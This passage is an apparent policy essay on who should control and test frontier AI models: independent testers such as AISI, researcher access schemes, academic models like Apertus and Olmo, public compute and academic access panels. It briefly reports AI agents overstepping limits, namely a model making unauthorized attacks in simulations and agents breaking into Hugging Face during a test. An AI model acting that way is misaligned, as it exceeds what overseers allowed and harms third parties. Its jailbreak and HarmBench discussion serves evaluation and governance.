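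Voluntary access clearly produced useful information. But for a short period of several weeks, AISI couldn't test some of the strongest new models before their release. It had no legal right to insist, and needed both the company's consent and the US government's approval. The British government had said in 2024 that it might establish the institute in law. A British law could require tests before a company sold a model in Britain, but it could not force US officials to let the company hand the model over.

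### Critics the developer did not choose

A model's developers tend to share assumptions about how it might fail, so outsiders are more likely to notice what they missed. AISI's testers, for example, caught GPT-6 Astra making unauthorized attacks in simulations, although OpenAI had praised its alignment. But testers picked by the developer may also share its priorities, and they know that they might not be invited back after a harsh report.

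A developer that wants people to believe its model is safe has something to gain from testers it can't steer, because finding no fault is stronger evidence when the tester was free to look anywhere. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 30% chance of a serious fault. A tester who can look anywhere would find the fault 80% of the time, while one whom the developer has steered towards its own concerns would find it 30% of the time. If the first tester finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 8%, compared with about 23% if the second finds nothing.

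Companies' most serious objection is security. Every outsider with access is another person whose account a spy could steal, and criminals would want a model without safeguards. AISI's own incident shows that testers can also make mistakes. AISI had left internet access on during the test, which was its standard practice at the time, and has since stopped doing so.

But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month, during one of OpenAI's own tests. Dangerous tests need strong containment whoever runs them. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical tests, and proposes shared definitions for levels of access. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* says a company could give access to one outsider for every five employees who have it without increasing its risk much. This assumes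 that outsiders are about as careful as employees, which a company would have to check.

To give outside researchers access, companies would have to vet applicants, build secure tools and supply computing power. Shevlane recognized in 2022 that the infrastructure might be too expensive for small developers, but cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. OpenAI has committed more than $250 million through 2027 to supporting outside science, so it could probably afford to let some researchers study its models in depth. One commenter expects companies to need secure fine-tuning tools anyway, as they rely less on trusting their own staff.

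Trade secrets are harder to protect, because the information that helps a researcher can also help a rival. For example, researchers have shown that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its top layer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the balance between research access and commercial concerns as an unsolved problem. Shevlane suggested that approved researchers could inspect a model on the developer's servers if they agreed not to share details that would help others copy it. Such an agreement would have to leave them free to publish the faults they found, or the company could use it to silence them.

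Harrington and Vermeulen propose that an independent body choose the researchers. The company could still set security rules, but it couldn't reject someone because of what she might find. The US government's National AI Research Resource pilot already works partly this way. Companies donate credits for their models, and researchers apply to the National Science Foundation for the credits. OpenAI gave $1.25 million in credits for work on safety, evaluations and effects on society. Anthropic's credits could not go to research on model safety, so an independent body would also need the power to decide which subjects qualify.

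## Models and computing that universities control

Academic institutions already build language models and decide how to release them. Swiss universities built Apertus, a project led from Stanford built Marin, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, built Olmo. All three publish nearly everything about their models, but none is close to the frontier. Building a frontier model would take far more money, chips and engineers than any of the three has.

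### Who paid for Apertus, Olmo and Marin

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the language model Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), they decided to build it because Switzerland had just opened Alps, a publicly funded supercomputer large enough to train it. They also wanted Switzerland to keep some control over AI, and to show that developers could respect the rights of people who own the training data. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus* lists the funders as the board that oversees the federal universities, partners such as the telecoms company Swisscom, and CSCS, which gave more than 10 million GPU-hours to this and related models.

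The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, estimate that the main training run took about 6 million GPU-hours, on up to 4,096 of Alps's 10,752 GPUs. This excludes time lost to failures. A fault in a GPU driver made performance unpredictable, and a bug in the operating system crashed machines. Even with a public computer, the universities still depended on companies, because engineers from the hardware companies HPE and Nvidia helped solve such problems. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) calls their support "instrumental".

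Ai2 relies on private wealth, public grants and company money. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded it in 2014, and its main funder is now a $3.1 billion foundation created on his instructions. Ai2 also has $75 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $77 million from Nvidia to build open models for science, according to the University of New Mexico (UNM, 2025). It released Olmo 3, with up to 32 billion parameters, in November 2025. Data Phoenix's *Ai2's OLMo 3.1* reports that Ai2 ran 21 more days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs for the 3.1 update a month later. That is about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 2% of the main Apertus run.

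Marin began in 2025 and trained its first models on chips that Google provided. Its researchers share their experiments in progress, including the ones that fail.

Apertus and Olmo are also much more open than most open-weight models. The Apertus team published the weights, earlier versions saved during training, the training code and the scripts for rebuilding the data, under a licence that allows commercial use. Ai2 publishes the entire "model flow", as its paper *Olmo 3* calls it, so that users can trace results back to the training data.

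### How far they trail the frontier

Models can be compared by the compute used to train them. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so the comparison requires only each model's number of parameters multiplied by its number of training tokens. The frontier run in the table is the earlier example of 100,000 H100s running for 100 days, or 240 million GPU-hours. Alps's GPUs are of the same generation as the H100.

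| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (Apertus = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | 8 billion | 12.7 trillion | 0.1 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | 0.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 1 |
| Frontier run, around 2024 | – | – | 40 |

Training compute doubles about every five months, so a 40-fold gap is about 27 months of growth. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, similarly estimated that the model's first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

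Martin Jaggi, who co-leads Apertus, is more optimistic. In an interview with the Swiss software company ti&m, he said that open-weight models were only a few months behind commercial ones, and models with published training data a few months behind those. But Nathan Lambert, who led the later stages of Olmo's training, considers Olmo "far from the frontier", even compared with models of its own size. After leaving Ai2, he wrote in *Farewell Ai2* that fully open methods for these later stages were "about as far behind as they ever have been". He had no obvious reason to play down his own work, so the longer estimates seem more believable.

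A model can be useful without being near the frontier. Imanol Schlag, another of the project's leaders, says in the announcement by CSCS (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents, including sensitive ones from its migration office, without sending them to a commercial provider. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, also handles images and audio. Ibrahim reports that Liip, a Zurich digital agency, found this version better than the first but still too likely to make statements that its sources didn't support. Liip has not used Apertus for clients.

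A model two years behind Claude Mythos Preview would lack the hacking ability that made access to Mythos valuable and risky. Universities that own such a model gain independence in their own work, but no say over the models that governments and companies argue about.

### How the developers decide on release

The developers of all three models set out to make them open, so they had largely decided to release them before training began. The Apertus team still checked for reasons to wait, testing by hand whether the model would help with weapons, medical disinformation or propaganda in less common languages. They found things to improve, but nothing that would have "warranted the delay of the model release".

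The team removed toxic text and personal data before training because anyone can strip the built-in refusals from a published model. For the same reason, it did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks (requests worded to get past safeguards) and left that to whoever runs the model.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also compared models on HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful help, some of them worded as jailbreaks.

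| Model | Developer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | Academic | 5% |
| Olmo 2 32B | Academic | 23% |
| Apertus 70B | Academic | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Company | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Company | 39% |

The academic models vary about as much as the company ones, so readers can infer little about a model's safeguards from the fact that a university built it. The Apertus developers had the same conflict of interest as a company's staff, since they tested their own model and judged whether the results were good enough. They had several years of work and a public launch at stake, though no sales.

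### What public computers could supply

Large public computers could carry out part of a frontier training run if everyone else stopped using them. The table assumes that every GPU works on the run for 100 days and performs as well as an H100.

| Public computer | GPUs | Share of the 2024 frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 5% |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 11% |
| JUPITER, Germany (a European project) | about 24,000 | 24% |

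These shares shrink quickly. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every five months, it grew almost 30-fold in the two years after 2024, and JUPITER could supply less than 1% of the compute for such a run today.

Funding is a better measure of the American schemes' size than the number of chips. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. The Genesis Mission, the US Energy Department's programme for AI in science, offered research teams $293 million in March.

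If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 2024 run would cost $480 million in compute alone. The $35 million NAIRR award would cover 7% of that, and the $293 million in Genesis money would cover 61%. The actual shares would be smaller, because the NAIRR award has to pay for running a service and many teams will share the Genesis money.

Governments also plan much bigger machines. In 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a computer with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs for Argonne National Laboratory, and the European Union wants several "gigafactories" of about that size. Solstice or a single gigafactory could handle the whole 2024 run. But both plans rely on private partners, and to use the machines that way, officials would have to favour one model over hundreds of other projects. Apertus has already caused a smaller dispute of this kind. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, told Ibrahim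 that people disagree about how much of Switzerland's public computing it should get.

More public computing would not necessarily help all academics equally, and "academic control" of a frontier model could easily mean control by a few rich universities. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. The first phase of the Genesis call closed about six weeks after it opened, a deadline that Allen and Taufer think may favour institutions that already have partners and administrative staff.

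### Konwinski's research commons

Andy Konwinski co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity. He is spending $100 million of his own money through the non-profit Laude Institute to support open AI research, according to *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026). After the protest over Claude Fable 5, he objected less to Anthropic's limit on AI research than to its belief that it had the right to decide. He writes that "good intentions are not a governance system" in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*.

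He proposes a research commons where scientists from many institutions could work at the frontier without joining a leading company. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it and supply computing power, engineers and access to the best models. He expects it to have less money than the largest companies and hopes this will push researchers towards new methods.

Konwinski doesn't explain who would set the access rules or how the commons would protect its model weights. If companies contributed models, they would probably want a say in who used them, and researchers would again need a company's permission. If the commons trained a dangerous model itself, someone would have to decide whether to publish it. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he argues that more researchers should study the dangers and correct mistakes. That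 approach works well for fixing flaws in a model, but less well for limiting harm once a copy has been stolen or published.

Money is the other difficulty. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars, so his own $100 million would cover at most a tenth of it. It goes much further on smaller projects. The Laude Institute has given grants to 15 research teams, one of which built a test that Anthropic's chief executive mentioned when he launched Claude 4.

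### A laboratory modelled on CERN

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is a popular template for an international AI laboratory because it built machines that no single university could afford. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. In an AI laboratory on the same pattern, governments would pay and their representatives would decide who could use the models.

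An AI laboratory modelled on CERN would have no ready-made way to guard its model weights. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public, which suits particle physics because a rival gains little by stealing a measurement. A frontier model, however, is useful to armies and criminals as soon as they have a copy. The AI laboratory could publish its findings but keep the weights on its own servers, where visiting scientists could inspect and fine-tune the model. It would still need to vet those visitors, and member states that distrust each other might disagree about whom to admit.

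If Konwinski's estimate is right, CERN's budget of a little over a billion Swiss francs a year would also be too small. A laboratory that trained a new frontier model every year might need several times as much, and the governments funding it could instead spend that money on their own companies.

Eight Stanford academics proposed a more modest plan in a letter to the White House (Stanford HAI, 2025). Universities, government and industry would form a consortium, inspired by national laboratories such as Stanford's particle accelerator centre, SLAC, and share data, computing and "custom-built open-access foundation models". Open access removes the need to guard the models' weights, but only if the models are safe to publish, and the letter doesn't settle who would decide whether they are. Stanford would probably be one of the main beneficiaries of funding for the consortium, so its arguments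 deserve the same scrutiny as a company's.

### The case for academic control

The best reason to prefer academics is that they don't depend on selling the model for income. A university has less to gain from rushing a release to beat a rival's product or from hiding a fault that might put off customers. Stanford HAI adds that academics can take on risky, curiosity-driven questions that may never make money.

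Academics still have commercial ties. Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn one of Google's weather models into an open climate tool (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). The Apertus team got its first direct feedback from everyday use through a partnership with the technology company Proton, which put Apertus in its AI assistant (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*). Such partnerships can be useful, but a team that relies on them has a reason to keep its partners happy.

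The duty to publish has a clearer benefit. Ai2 reports that outside researchers have used its open models and data to find unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and reuse of human-written text. AI Singapore, which adapts models to South-East Asian languages, chose Apertus partly because it could see exactly what data the developers had used.

Peer review is a weaker argument for university-controlled models. Reviewers usually read a paper after the researchers have finished the work, and often after they have released the model. They can catch a false claim but can't withdraw a release. To make peer review part of release decisions, a university would have to let outside reviewers test a model before its release and give them the power to delay it.

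### The case against

Cost is the most obvious objection, and Ai2's recent history supports it. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 because he wanted to do research on the largest models. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Microsoft then hired Farhadi and Hanna Hajishirzi, who had led Olmo. According to Heath, the best-paying AI companies now pay more than ten times what universities do, up from two or three times a decade ago.

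Ai2 still releases good research tools. In October it released new software for training large models, and in November it published Olmicro, a set of five small models with up to 2.7 billion parameters for studying how abilities develop during training. But training models this small does not give Ai2 control over a frontier model.

Funders can also change what they support. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that Ai2's main funder prefers practical uses of AI to costly research on frontier models, and is replacing annual funding with funding for individual proposals. A university that depends on a government faces a similar risk, because a minister who disliked a model's answers, or wanted the model for the army, could threaten the next grant. Having several funders helps, as Ai2's split between the NSF, Nvidia and a foundation shows, but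 it also gives more people influence.

Universities would probably struggle to guard a dangerous model because they have many visitors and short-term students, and they reward people for sharing their work. A doctoral student who found that a model could write new exploits would want to publish the discovery quickly. A university could build a separate secure laboratory with vetted staff, but the laboratory would lose much of the openness that made academic control attractive. Companies can also fail to guard their models, as when outsiders used Mythos Preview without permission for two weeks.

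Critics also expect universities to be slow. Ai2 had hoped to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025 but released it in November, though Lambert says the delay gave the team a chance to train a bigger model. A slow committee does less damage when deciding whether to release a dangerous model than when users need an urgent fix. A university that ran a model for the public would need staff who could shut off access at any hour without waiting for a committee.

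### Judging access without owning a model

Academics could influence who uses frontier models even if they don't build one. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) argues that universities need only enough computing power to test companies' claims and find risks without depending on those companies.

This would cost much less than a frontier model. A hypothetical centre with 100 specialists at $300,000 each and $20 million a year for computing and security would cost $50 million a year, about a tenth of the $480 million in rented chips for the 2024 run. Konwinski's $100 million could pay for two years. A national centre could do work that the typical academic, with four GPUs, can't do alone.

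A panel of academics could also help decide who gets gated access. Universities already have experience with a similar task through ACCESS, the NSF's programme for sharing national computing resources, which approves small requests quickly and sends large ones to a competitive review. A panel could likewise approve low-risk uses of a restricted model quickly and fully review applications from teams that want to write exploits. It would need security experts as well as professors, because a scientifically excellent project can still be dangerous. It would also need members from hospitals and small companies, because academics might otherwise favour other academics.

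The panel's members would have conflicts of interest too. Microsoft hired Farhadi, Hajishirzi and a third researcher, all of whom were expected to keep their posts at the University of Washington, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. They could not credibly judge access to a Microsoft model or a competitor's. Whole universities can also have conflicts of interest. UNSW Sydney is providing ChatGPT to more than 80,000 students and staff, and a university in that position might hesitate to criticize OpenAI.

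In *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don't Need AI Lock-In*, Smith (2026) suggests that universities could reduce that dependence by running their own system for logins, data and rules of use, and connecting it to models from several companies. UNSW is building something like this alongside its OpenAI contract. Such a system wouldn't give a university power over what a company releases, but a university that can easily switch companies is in a better position to ask for research access in its contract.

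An academic panel would have little power if companies could ignore it. A company might accept the panel's decisions voluntarily to gain public trust, then stop when one of them lost it an important customer. A law could make the decisions binding, but it would also have to settle who is liable if the panel approves a user over the company's objections and that user attacks a hospital.
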